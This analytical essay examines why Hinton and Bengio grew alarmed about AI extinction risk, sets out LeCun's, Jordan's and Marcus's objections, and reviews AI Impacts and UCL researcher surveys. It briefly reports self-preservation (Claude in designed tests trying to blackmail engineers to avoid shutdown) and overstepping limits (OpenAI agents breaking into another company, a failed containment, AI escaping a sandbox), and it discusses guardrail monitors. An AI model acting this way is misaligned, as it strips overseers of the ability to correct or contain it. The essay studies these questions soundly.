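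Freedom to speak explains some of the change in Hinton's tone. He said that anyone who works for a company censors themselves to some extent, and he gave this as one reason for leaving Google, along with his age and his wish to praise the company more credibly. The Spectator Australia reports that within minutes of the announcement, he told his interviewer he hadn't been able to sleep for months. If worry about AI was the cause, he was already more worried in March than "a bit" suggests. But he had publicly revised his timeline while still at Google, and when PBS asked what he could say now that he couldn't a few months earlier, he answered, "Not much, really." Leaving probably made his warnings blunter and more prominent but didn't cause the beliefs behind them. Leaving a company can't explain Bengio's change of mind, since he remained a university professor in Montreal.

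Both men fit the pattern in which people with secure positions are the first to defend a professionally risky idea. Hinton was 75 and close to retirement, and Bengio, at 59, had tenure and the highest award in the field. But security only makes it easier to speak and doesn't explain why they became worried. LeCun had the same award and did not become worried, and Bengio was just as secure in 2019, when he was ignoring the risk.

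Social influence is harder to rule out, because people seldom know how much their friends influence them. Hinton talked regularly with Ilya Sutskever, a former student who was then chief scientist at OpenAI and, in Hinton's words, "quite concerned". Bengio credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. That lecture was in late May, two months after Bengio signed the pause letter, so it could have strengthened his view but not started it. Sutskever may have influenced Hinton earlier, but because OpenAI was building the most impressive systems, he could have passed on evidence as well as alarm. Both Hinton and Bengio were also long-standing colleagues of LeCun, whose reassurances did not stop them from becoming worried.

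Bengio noted in a 2024 essay that the three most cited experts in AI were now worried. At least two of them saw the same systems, knew each other well and used each other's arguments, so their views are not independent. Their agreement should count for more than one expert's opinion, but for less than the same agreement between strangers.

The best explanation for both men's change of mind is that new evidence about timing made the argument about goals, which they already half accepted, seem urgent. Readers who were also surprised by ChatGPT and find that argument plausible have the same reasons to change their minds. Those who reject it learn mainly that two very capable scientists were surprised by the speed of progress.

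### Small turns towards optimism in 2025 and 2026

Bengio's own research made him more hopeful about a technical solution. He introduced his "safer path" to a general audience at the TED conference on 8 April 2025 (*Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, 2025). His proposal, Scientist AI, is a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own to pursue in the world. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. If such a system worked, it would avoid the problem of subgoals because it would have no goals. By January 2026, this work had given him the optimism he described to Fortune.

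Bengio had built his public role on concern about AI, so his becoming less concerned suggests that he was still responding to evidence. But researchers tend to think highly of their own ideas, and it is hard to know whether a guardrail would hold against a system smarter than itself. His optimism was also narrow. In November 2026 he was warning of a race towards huge dangers. The two views are compatible, because he could think it more likely that a solution exists and less likely that companies in a race will wait for it.

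Hinton has had different reasons for hope. In May 2023 he could think of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. In August 2025 he drew on that case to propose that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it would care about people even after it no longer needed them. He did not know how to do this, so the proposal was more of a research aim than a finding.

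Hinton became slightly more optimistic about politics in September 2026, after joining a closed briefing for US senators. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he liked an idea raised there, that companies should have to prove an AI system safe before releasing it, as drug makers do. He didn't read too much into the meeting, because the senators who chose to attend were already more concerned about AI than the rest of Congress. He also thought there might be only a year or two left to put such rules in place.

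Hinton's estimate of the danger has barely moved. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had recently complained that "all of his predictions have been wrong" when Hinton replied in October 2026 that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Hinton said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang did have some grounds for complaint. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and in 2023 he conceded that progress in reading scans was slightly slower than he had expected. That is a reason to be cautious about his dates, but a weaker objection to his estimate of 10% to 20%, which no single outcome short of extinction could show to be wrong.

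In November 2026 a journalist asked Hinton whether AI might wipe out humanity. He replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He had used almost the same words in May 2023.

His view of who should deal with the danger has changed more. In 2023 he told PBS that the companies developing AI were better placed than governments to keep control of superintelligence, because they could experiment with it as they built it. By September 2026 he wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models. He considered the companies' own calls for a slowdown better than nothing but not enough.

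## Yann LeCun and Michael I. Jordan, who did not become worried

Yann LeCun saw the same chatbots as Hinton and Bengio at the same time. In June 2023, when both of them were warning of extinction, he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, wasn't persuaded either. LeCun had been a postdoc under Hinton in Toronto, and Bengio had been a postdoc under Jordan at MIT. Each pair disagreed about the risk, which suggests that alarm didn't spread mainly between teachers and students.

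In 2023 LeCun expected machines to outsmart people eventually, but not for many years. So his very low estimate of the risk, which Grey and Segerie put at under 0.01%, must come mostly from thinking that such machines are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, rather than that they are unlikely to arrive. If he gives them even a 50% chance of arriving, he must put the chance that they then cause a catastrophe below 1 in 5,000. Bengio usually replies to people who call catastrophe unlikely that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported for Fortune in October 2025. That is a good answer to somebody who says 1%, but LeCun's figure is at least a hundred times lower.

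### LeCun's case against language models

Most of what LeCun says in public concerns large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out the calculation he uses to argue that training on text alone will never bring them to human level. A large model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, at about three bytes each. That is nearly all the public text on the internet, and it takes up less than 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve delivers around two megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore seen at least as much data as the largest model has read.

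The arithmetic is right, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests. One moment of vision is almost identical to the next, so a terabyte from the eye contains far less new information than a terabyte of text. People who are blind from birth get none of this data and still develop human intelligence. The argument also applies only to models trained solely on text, and developers now train models on images and on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

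In a study from 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small model with well-chosen data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. But even if LeCun is completely right about language models, we would learn only which kind of AI will reach human level, and perhaps that it will take longer, not whether people could control it.

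### Gradual progress and safe jet engines

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun argued that AI improves gradually, in many separate fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He expects AI's economic effects to be slow too, because new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains (Axios, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*).

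Someone can share LeCun's view that progress will be gradual and still be alarmed. Paul Christiano long expected AI to take off relatively gradually and people to make it safe, but he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Gradual progress would help, since people could learn from small failures before large ones, but progress in one field can also speed up others. LeCun says that current AI only replays what people already know, but he makes an exception for mathematics and software, the skills people use to build better AI.

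LeCun's other argument is that safety is an engineering problem. He says in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without a test flight and hoped for the best. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet could blow up, he argues, but designing a reliable one takes expertise, and engineers spent decades doing it. In Seoul he went further and said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

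This argument is serious because many scenarios of AI catastrophe do describe the failure of a machine that nobody has designed yet, and it would be odd if its designers took no precautions. However, TIME added an editor's note that thousands of people had died during the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety. People could learn from plane crashes and keep improving aircraft, but Bengio doubts that they would get many chances to correct a superintelligent system. Unlike a jet engine, such a system might also look for gaps in its safety rules.

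LeCun's alternative to language models also raises the problem that worries Bengio. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that learn how the world works, plan actions "to fulfill an objective", and are controllable and safe by design. The designers would build in limits, and the system would choose the plan that best achieves its objective within them. Bengio's argument about loopholes concerns exactly this combination of a goal and a set of rules. LeCun needs to explain how to write limits that a very capable planner can't follow to the letter while defeating their purpose. His reassurance that current AI isn't smart enough to control people would also no longer apply if his own research succeeded.

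In the same talk he criticised language models because their makers rely on fine-tuning, or extra training, to make them safe. In Seoul he reassured his audience that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Both statements could be true if fine-tuning is good enough for weak systems, but then it gives little reason to expect strong ones to be safe.

LeCun's response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has a similar weakness. He told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. In the same week, an OpenAI safety researcher gave the same lack of understanding as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. LeCun concludes that competent engineers could have prevented the attack, which is probably true. But his optimism about future AI also requires that competent engineers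 will be in charge of it, and if the labs are as careless as he says, that is a reason for more worry.

### What LeCun has conceded since 2022

In January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, LeCun gave an example of something that no language model would ever learn. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He said that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not know it. ChatGPT could answer questions of this kind within a year or so. (By then the example was famous, so some of the answers may have come from discussions of it.)

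LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that language models "can't really reason" and can plan only things they were trained on. In October 2024 he said they lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, according to TechSpot. By 2026, according to *LLM-pilled*, French Tech Journal's report from the VivaTech conference in Paris, he was calling them superhuman at translation and some coding, though he still saw no path from them to human-level intelligence. Later, in Seoul, he added the exception for mathematics and software.

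The exception covers a lot, because it is hard to see how a system could do original mathematics without reasoning in some sense, or how OpenAI's agents could break into another company without planning. So he has largely given up two of the four items, at least in practice. His claim about the physical world is as strong as it was, and he made it from the start, so he isn't simply inventing a new requirement every time a machine meets an old one. But he once presented these weaknesses as parts of a single deficiency, and language models now seem able to overcome some of them without overcoming the others.

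### Michael Jordan's objection to the whole subject

Jordan, 70, is an emeritus professor at Berkeley and now works at Inria, France's national computer science institute. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he calls superintelligence a science fiction term that is fine as a topic of conversation but very harmful as the dominant way of talking about AI. He doesn't say that superintelligence is far off or easy to control. He prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon, where the important questions are who supplies the data, who makes decisions with it and who gains.

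Jordan's 2019 essay *Artificial Intelligence. The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* gives an example from his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound showed white spots around the baby's heart, and a geneticist told the couple that these were a marker for Down syndrome. Jordan found that the statistics came from an older study with a lower-resolution machine, so the spots on the newer machine were probably noise. The geneticist had noticed a rise in such diagnoses when the new machine arrived. Many couples must have agreed to a test that carries a risk of miscarriage because of this kind of mistake. Nobody had noticed that statistics from one machine were being applied to another, and the mistake did not involve a machine with goals or unusual intelligence.

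This is a strong argument that ordinary data systems can do serious harm, and that a debate about extinction could distract people from that harm. It doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, since both dangers could be real.

Jordan addresses Hinton's argument directly but gets it partly wrong. He says Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain functions and can copy it in silicon, then pool what the copies learn until growth becomes exponential. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan says. But since 2023 Hinton has actually feared that digital systems differ from brains and may be better, and pooling what identical copies learn is routine engineering. Jordan's objection to the last step is stronger, because sharing knowledge between copies doesn't by itself produce runaway growth.

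Jordan's comments on the July incident resemble LeCun's. He says chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go. But engineers do set off explosions for that purpose, inside chambers strong enough to contain them. The valid complaint is that OpenAI's containment failed.

Jordan spends much of the interview giving a social explanation for the alarm. He says that many of the worried young people at AI companies aren't really engineers, that they spend their time among others who talk about grand science fiction ideas, and that resigning in public lets them feel virtuous while they keep their stock options. He may be partly right, since people in a small community do pick up each other's beliefs. But if this explained the alarm, it should be rare outside that community, and Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in Toronto and Montreal. Jordan himself taught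 at Berkeley for decades, surrounded by these conversations, without becoming worried. He treats Bengio as a partial exception because Bengio does practical work on safety. He says that Hinton has never created a company offering real services, but this is about Hinton's career and doesn't address his argument.

### Gary Marcus and the disagreements among sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has criticized deep learning for even longer than LeCun has criticized language models. But in March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause. He did not sign the one-sentence statement on extinction two months later, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He could imagine someone using AI to cause chaos in markets, the United States blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating to nuclear war. "Extinction? I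 don't know," he said in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

Marcus (2026) sets out his current position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published on 10 September. He writes that AI is already causing harm and that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he doesn't believe that they are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if they were, he says, somebody would have to explain how motive and intelligence lead to the death of every human being, and he has never seen anyone do this well. He thinks the people who predict human extinction know nothing about how wars work.

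The usual reply is that you can expect to lose to a much better chess player without being able to predict the moves. That is fair, but killing eight billion people is harder than winning a game, and it is reasonable to ask for at least one plausible route. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman have tried to supply several. According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, their paper classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives scenarios for each class. A more basic problem is that existential risk also includes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, so the overall risk could be high even if Marcus is right about extinction by 2030.

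The three sceptics contradict each other on several points.

| | LeCun | Jordan | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Expects it eventually, but not from language models | Science fiction | Expects it eventually |
| Why people at AI companies warn of extinction | Delusion and paranoia | Naivety, cynicism and a wish for attention | Many of them sincerely believe it |
| What the warnings do for the companies | Terrible marketing | Give them an excuse when they miss targets | Bring in billions from investors |
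| Slowing AI development | Opposes it | Calls the companies' proposals theatre | Signed the 2023 pause letter |

LeCun and Marcus can't both be right about the effect on the companies. They also differ over Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the argument that September. Marcus defends him as a credible witness to what people inside the labs believe, though not as an expert on extinction. Counting "sceptics" as a single block of expert opinion therefore groups together people who reject different parts of the argument. All three sceptics agree that talk of extinction is harmful. That might be a reason to say less about it, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false, because a true warning can also be harmful.

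### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* cites LeCun's earlier remark that before worrying about superintelligent AI, we need a system that is smarter than a house cat. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took a mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence, according to Imperatrice (2026) in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*.

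AI has surpassed cats at some tasks, such as proving theorems, but not at physical ones, such as jumping onto an unfamiliar bookcase. LeCun plainly means physical ability, so his condition has not been met. But the cat and car tests both measure capability, so a machine that passed them should make him expect superhuman AI sooner without making him much more afraid of it.

Evidence about control could make him more afraid, but he blamed the July attack on bad engineering. That explanation is plausible for one incident, but if he can explain every future incident the same way, none will ever count as evidence. It would be fairer to agree in advance that an incident counts if an AI with a harmless task breaks out of a sandbox that an independent team has approved. In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, Goldman (2026) recalls Anthropic's finding that Claude sometimes tried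 to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. That comes a little closer to meeting these conditions, but Anthropic had designed the scenarios to test the model.

Jordan's objection is harder to test because he rejects the question. His firm predictions are about business, and they could come true whether or not AI is dangerous. He is almost certain that companies will move to open-weight models, which they can run themselves, and he thinks this could threaten the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic.

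The prediction in Marcus's headline has a deadline, the end of 2030, but humanity's survival until then would be only weak evidence for his view. Someone who gave extinction a 10% chance by then expected survival with 90% probability, and Marcus expected it with nearly 100%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. A convincing account of how a war between people and machines would go might change his mind sooner, since he says that is what is missing.

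Sceptics may not usually change their minds because of tests like these. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue that AI would need to have desires before it could want to kill anyone. In October 2026 he described his old objections as first-layer arguments, meaning those that occur to people when they start thinking about a subject and already have well-known answers. He had put off reading about the risk, partly because he feared the moral responsibilities that would come with believing in it. After reading, he was still very uncertain but took the risk more seriously. LeCun's point about what AI can't do today is a first-layer argument, but his argument from engineering isn't, because the reply to it depends on how often people will get a second chance, which nobody knows.

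### The sceptics' own interests

LeCun says that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He means effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in risks from AI, and he points out that Anthropic's president is married to a founder of Coefficient Giving, one of the movement's main funders. Effective altruism has certainly shaped opinion at some labs, but it doesn't explain Bengio's change of mind well. His nonprofit LawZero, which is funded by Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and the Gates Foundation, launched in 2025, two years after he became worried.

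LeCun has commercial interests too. When he dismissed the risk in 2023, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which stood to lose from strict regulation. He has since left for his own company, AMI Labs, to build what he calls world models, which are systems that learn how their surroundings behave (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Constantin (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that in June 2026 he was warning of a "big bubble explosion" at other AI labs while raising $1 billion for his alternative. Investors have more reason to fund AMI if they think language models are a dead end.

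Money probably isn't the source of LeCun's views on language models or extinction. He was already criticising language models while his employer, Meta, was spending heavily on them, and his opinion about extinction stayed the same when he changed employers. Reputation is harder to rule out, since he has spent years telling audiences that the field is on the wrong path, and a language model that reached human level would publicly prove him wrong.

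Jordan has no obvious financial stake, though he heads a research chair in "markets and learning", and people who see AI as an economic system will value that work more than people who fear a superintelligence. Marcus sold a machine learning company to Uber, according to Improve the News, and his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, has over 123,000 subscribers, many of whom presumably read it for criticism of the AI industry. He has also been committed since 2012 to the view that deep learning is "a better ladder" that won't necessarily reach the moon, and he repeated the line in a presentation to the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office. These interests don't show that any of the sceptics is wrong, but they do mean that the sceptics are no more disinterested than the people they accuse.

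### A researcher whose worry fell

The clearest case of a senior researcher becoming less worried is Bengio, whose work on Scientist AI had made him more hopeful by January 2026. He told Goldman that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier but was now "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that they could do it within a reasonable number of years. He didn't credit a single breakthrough, and he admitted that few others working on catastrophic risk agree with him.

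None of the sceptics' arguments had persuaded him. He still thought that AI agents were becoming more capable very fast and that their behaviour might become less predictable. He also thought a technical solution would not be enough, because somebody could use a safe and powerful system as "a tool of domination".

Bengio's interests need the same scrutiny. LawZero's donors are most likely to give if they believe that the danger is grave and that research can reduce it, which is now roughly his position. He is probably sincere, but the bias he admits to having had before 2023 could also affect how he judges a research programme he hopes will save people.

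There may be many more cases like this. Researchers who become alarmed can resign, sign a letter and expect reporters to call, but those who decide the danger is smaller than they feared have no reason to announce it. Their change of mind would show up only in a survey that questions the same researchers repeatedly.

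## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2026

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time it wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. These are repeated cross-sections, so they can't show who changed their mind, but they happen to allow a comparison of the field before and after ChatGPT. The 2022 survey closed in August, almost four months before ChatGPT's release. The next one opened in October 2023, after GPT-4, the two open letters and Hinton's departure from Google. If those events had alarmed the whole field as much as they alarmed Hinton and Bengio, the answers should have changed a lot.

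*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The forecast date moved 13 years in that one year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. But the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

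### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17%). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and invited everyone whose address it could find. Of the 20,066 addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded (15% of those with working addresses).

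The organisers sent at least four reminders and paid participants $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. They had first tested the payment on a small group, which responded at a much higher rate than an unpaid group. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong opinions about risk would have no special reason to take part.

Most of the respondents were not eminent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports that half had worked in their main area of AI for five years or less. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in industry were also under-represented. This limits what the surveys can show about senior researchers, though seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely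 bad outcome was.

Given their short careers, more than half of the 2023 respondents were probably not yet working in their area when AI Impacts ran the first survey in 2016. The typical answer was 5% in both surveys, but it came from two largely different groups, so it doesn't show that individual researchers held the same opinion for seven years.

Each respondent saw a randomly assigned subset of the questions. Everyone received the general question about the long-run effects of HLMI, then one of several versions of a question about extinction. Because the versions were assigned at random, any large difference between answers to different versions must come from the wording.

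| What respondents had to estimate | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

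### Why the median could stay at 5%

In the general question, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% among five kinds of effect on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The question is therefore only about danger, not arrival. A researcher who now expected HLMI in 2047 instead of 2060, but thought it would be just as dangerous, should have given the same answer as before.

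ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave researchers good reason to change their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, but much less reason to change their estimates of the danger. This helps explain why the median risk estimate stayed flat.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the extinction questions do not assume that HLMI will exist, and the medians for the two versions used in both years did not change either. But those two versions have no deadline, so somebody who already expected HLMI to arrive eventually has no reason to raise their estimate of the total risk just because they now expect it sooner.

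Only the 100-year version of the question, introduced in 2023, has a deadline. Even that version would probably have shown very little change when researchers came to expect HLMI sooner. Suppose a researcher raises the chance that HLMI arrives within a century from 80% to 85%, but still puts the chance of catastrophe at 6% if it does. The overall risk goes from 4.8% to 5.1%, and most people would write 5% both times. A question about the risk before 2050 would have been far more sensitive to changes in timelines, but the surveys didn't include one.

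The median also tracks changes in opinion poorly. In 2023, 42% of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, about 20% put it at 5% or more but below 10%, and 38% put it at 10% or more. Because so many answers were in the middle band, many respondents could change theirs without moving the median. In 2022, 48% put the probability at 10% or more. If two or three more respondents in every hundred had done so, the median would have doubled to 10%.

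By these other measures, the field became less worried after ChatGPT. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell by ten points, more than chance would plausibly produce in samples of this size, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

The fall may instead be due to missing answers in 2022. Only 559 of that year's 738 respondents answered the general question, because many had abandoned the survey before reaching it, while nearly everyone answered it in 2023. If the people who gave up in 2022 were mostly unworried, the 2022 figures were too high. In the most extreme case, where none of the missing 179 would have given 10% or more, the true share for 2022 was about 36%, slightly below the figure for 2023.

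The averages for the two direct questions barely changed, but only about 150 people answered each in 2022, so a shift of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed. It seems safe to conclude that researchers' estimates of the danger did not rise much, but the results don't show that they fell.

Some opinions about safety changed a lot, but mostly before ChatGPT. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and then only to 70% in 2023. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and then stayed there.

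The typical answer was already 5% before Hinton and Bengio spoke out, so they probably didn't create this level of concern, and they don't seem to have raised it. This is some evidence against the idea that alarm spread from a few famous people to the rest of the field.

The median has not been 5% in every survey since 2016. Grace and colleagues also report a separate 2019 survey, in which 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors gave probabilities for the same five kinds of outcome. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The typical researcher probably has no precise number in mind, and the median jumps between round figures depending on who happens to reply. It seems less likely that the field became much calmer by 2019 and then returned to exactly its old level of worry.

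### A survey can move when nobody changes their mind

The results of a repeated cross-sectional survey depend on who replies, even if the field and the question stay the same. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 600 put the risk at 2% and 400 put it at 20%. If 15% of each group reply in the first year, there are 90 low answers and 60 high ones, with a median of 2% and a mean of 9.2%.

The next year AI risk is in the news, and the worried researchers are more willing to reply. Their response rate rises to 25% while the others' stays at 15%, which gives 90 low answers and 100 high ones. The mean rises to 11.5% and the median rises tenfold to 20%, even though nobody has changed their mind and nobody has joined or left the field.

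A survey can just as easily miss a real change of opinion. Suppose that 100 of the unworried researchers become worried, so that each group has 500 members. Suppose also that the worried are now tired of the subject and only 12% of them reply, while 18% of the others do, perhaps because they want to correct the record. The survey then gets 90 low answers and 60 high ones, exactly as in the first year, and shows no change even though a tenth of the field has changed its mind.

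Grace and colleagues added new venues in 2023. To check whether this had distorted the results, they compared the new authors' opinions with those of NeurIPS and ICML authors, and found them similar. The two surveys' overall response rates were also close, at 17% and 15%. These findings make a large distortion less likely, but only a panel could rule out a change in the mix of opinions among those who replied.

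### Objections to the 5% figure

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to how the questions are framed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that merely asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

This objection is partly right. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible has to imagine it anyway to answer the general question, so their answer isn't an estimate of what will really happen. Anyone who quotes the 5% as the overall chance of disaster is leaving out the assumption that HLMI will exist. However, the direct questions don't include that assumption, and their medians are the same or higher, so the assumption can't explain the 5%.

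The other part of the criticism, that a question can suggest an idea to respondents, is harder to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the series, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the organisers use several wordings to see how much the wording matters, and that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction.

The wording of the question affects the answers quite a lot. In 2023 the mean answer to the general question was 9%, but the same group's mean for extinction or permanent disempowerment was between 14% and 19%, depending on which version of the question they saw. Those outcomes should count among the extremely bad ones, so their probability shouldn't be higher than the general figure. Perhaps people give smaller numbers when they have to divide 100% among five possibilities.

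Answers to the extinction questions were inconsistent in a similar way. Respondents asked about the risk that losing control of AI would destroy humanity gave a median of 10%, while those asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity in any way gave 5%, even though the second risk includes the first. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

Researchers may not be used to thinking in probabilities. They might write 5% to mean "very unlikely" when a number such as 0.001% would express their opinion better. In a separate study, college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning.

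Grace reasonably replies that someone who thinks the chance is a tiny fraction of a percent, but feels obliged to write a whole number, would presumably write 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too meant a minuscule number. She adds that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect of the lightning example, and that it isn't clear that the lower answers are better.

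So the 5% probably means something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it". It is too imprecise to distinguish 3% from 8%, and it would be a mistake to multiply it by eight billion people and treat the result as a forecast.

### How much could the missing 85% matter?

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey did not respond. If those who did not respond find talk of extinction ridiculous, the published figures overstate the field's concern.

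Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this bias is large. The invitation didn't mention risk. Only about 5% of the people who started the 2023 survey stopped before the end, and we would expect more to stop if the extinction questions were driving sceptics away. This argument doesn't work for 2022, when 27% of respondents didn't finish. In an earlier test, invitations with the logos of different organisations, including one well known for its concern about AI, got similar response rates.

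Her strongest evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as everyone else, so the headline figure isn't due to researchers already worried about AI risk. But every subgroup is still missing the researchers who would have given a lower number and never replied, for example because they think forecasting the future of AI is a waste of time.

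In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of the people who didn't respond would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would fall just below 5%. That difference is fairly small, so the exact median doesn't deserve much weight. But a true median of 3% or 4% would still be far above LeCun's estimate, and the pattern of non-response would have to be very strange for it to be as low as his.

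Some people refuse to answer surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded, and 12 people used it. Two wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, including campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands can't show how common such refusals are.

### Ask researchers what worries them, and few say extinction

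In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 authors of AI papers from a large online preprint archive to take a survey, without payment. They analysed 4,260 responses and reported the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). It was the largest survey of AI researchers that they knew of. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

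Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use of AI (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and his co-authors conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and they present the result as a corrective to the attention given to extinction.

The two teams disagree about each other's methods. AI Impacts gives the UCL survey's response rate as 4%, while the UCL team gives 7.6%. Both figures are correct, since 7.6% of the people invited started the survey but only about 4% were included in the analysis. If only finished surveys are counted, the response rates are about 5% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts in 2023. UCL's lower rate leaves more room for bias in its results.

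O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and that asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views. The first objection is fair to raise, since one of the survey's main funders was Open Philanthropy, which also funds a lot of work on reducing that risk. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. The second objection seems mistaken, because the AI Impacts results contain plenty of disagreement and uncertainty. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one.

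The surveys contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Respondents could name only one worry, and they named so many different things that each got a small share. Privacy got 4% and the environmental harm from developing AI got 1.3%, but this doesn't mean that AI researchers don't care about privacy or the environment. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the full list of categories, which includes existential risk (3.4%), the alignment and control of AI (4%), and the disempowerment of humanity (1%). Together these three make up about 8% of responses, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category. That would put concern about losing control close to concern about misinformation.

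AI Impacts' respondents ranked their worries similarly. In 2023, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario on the list.

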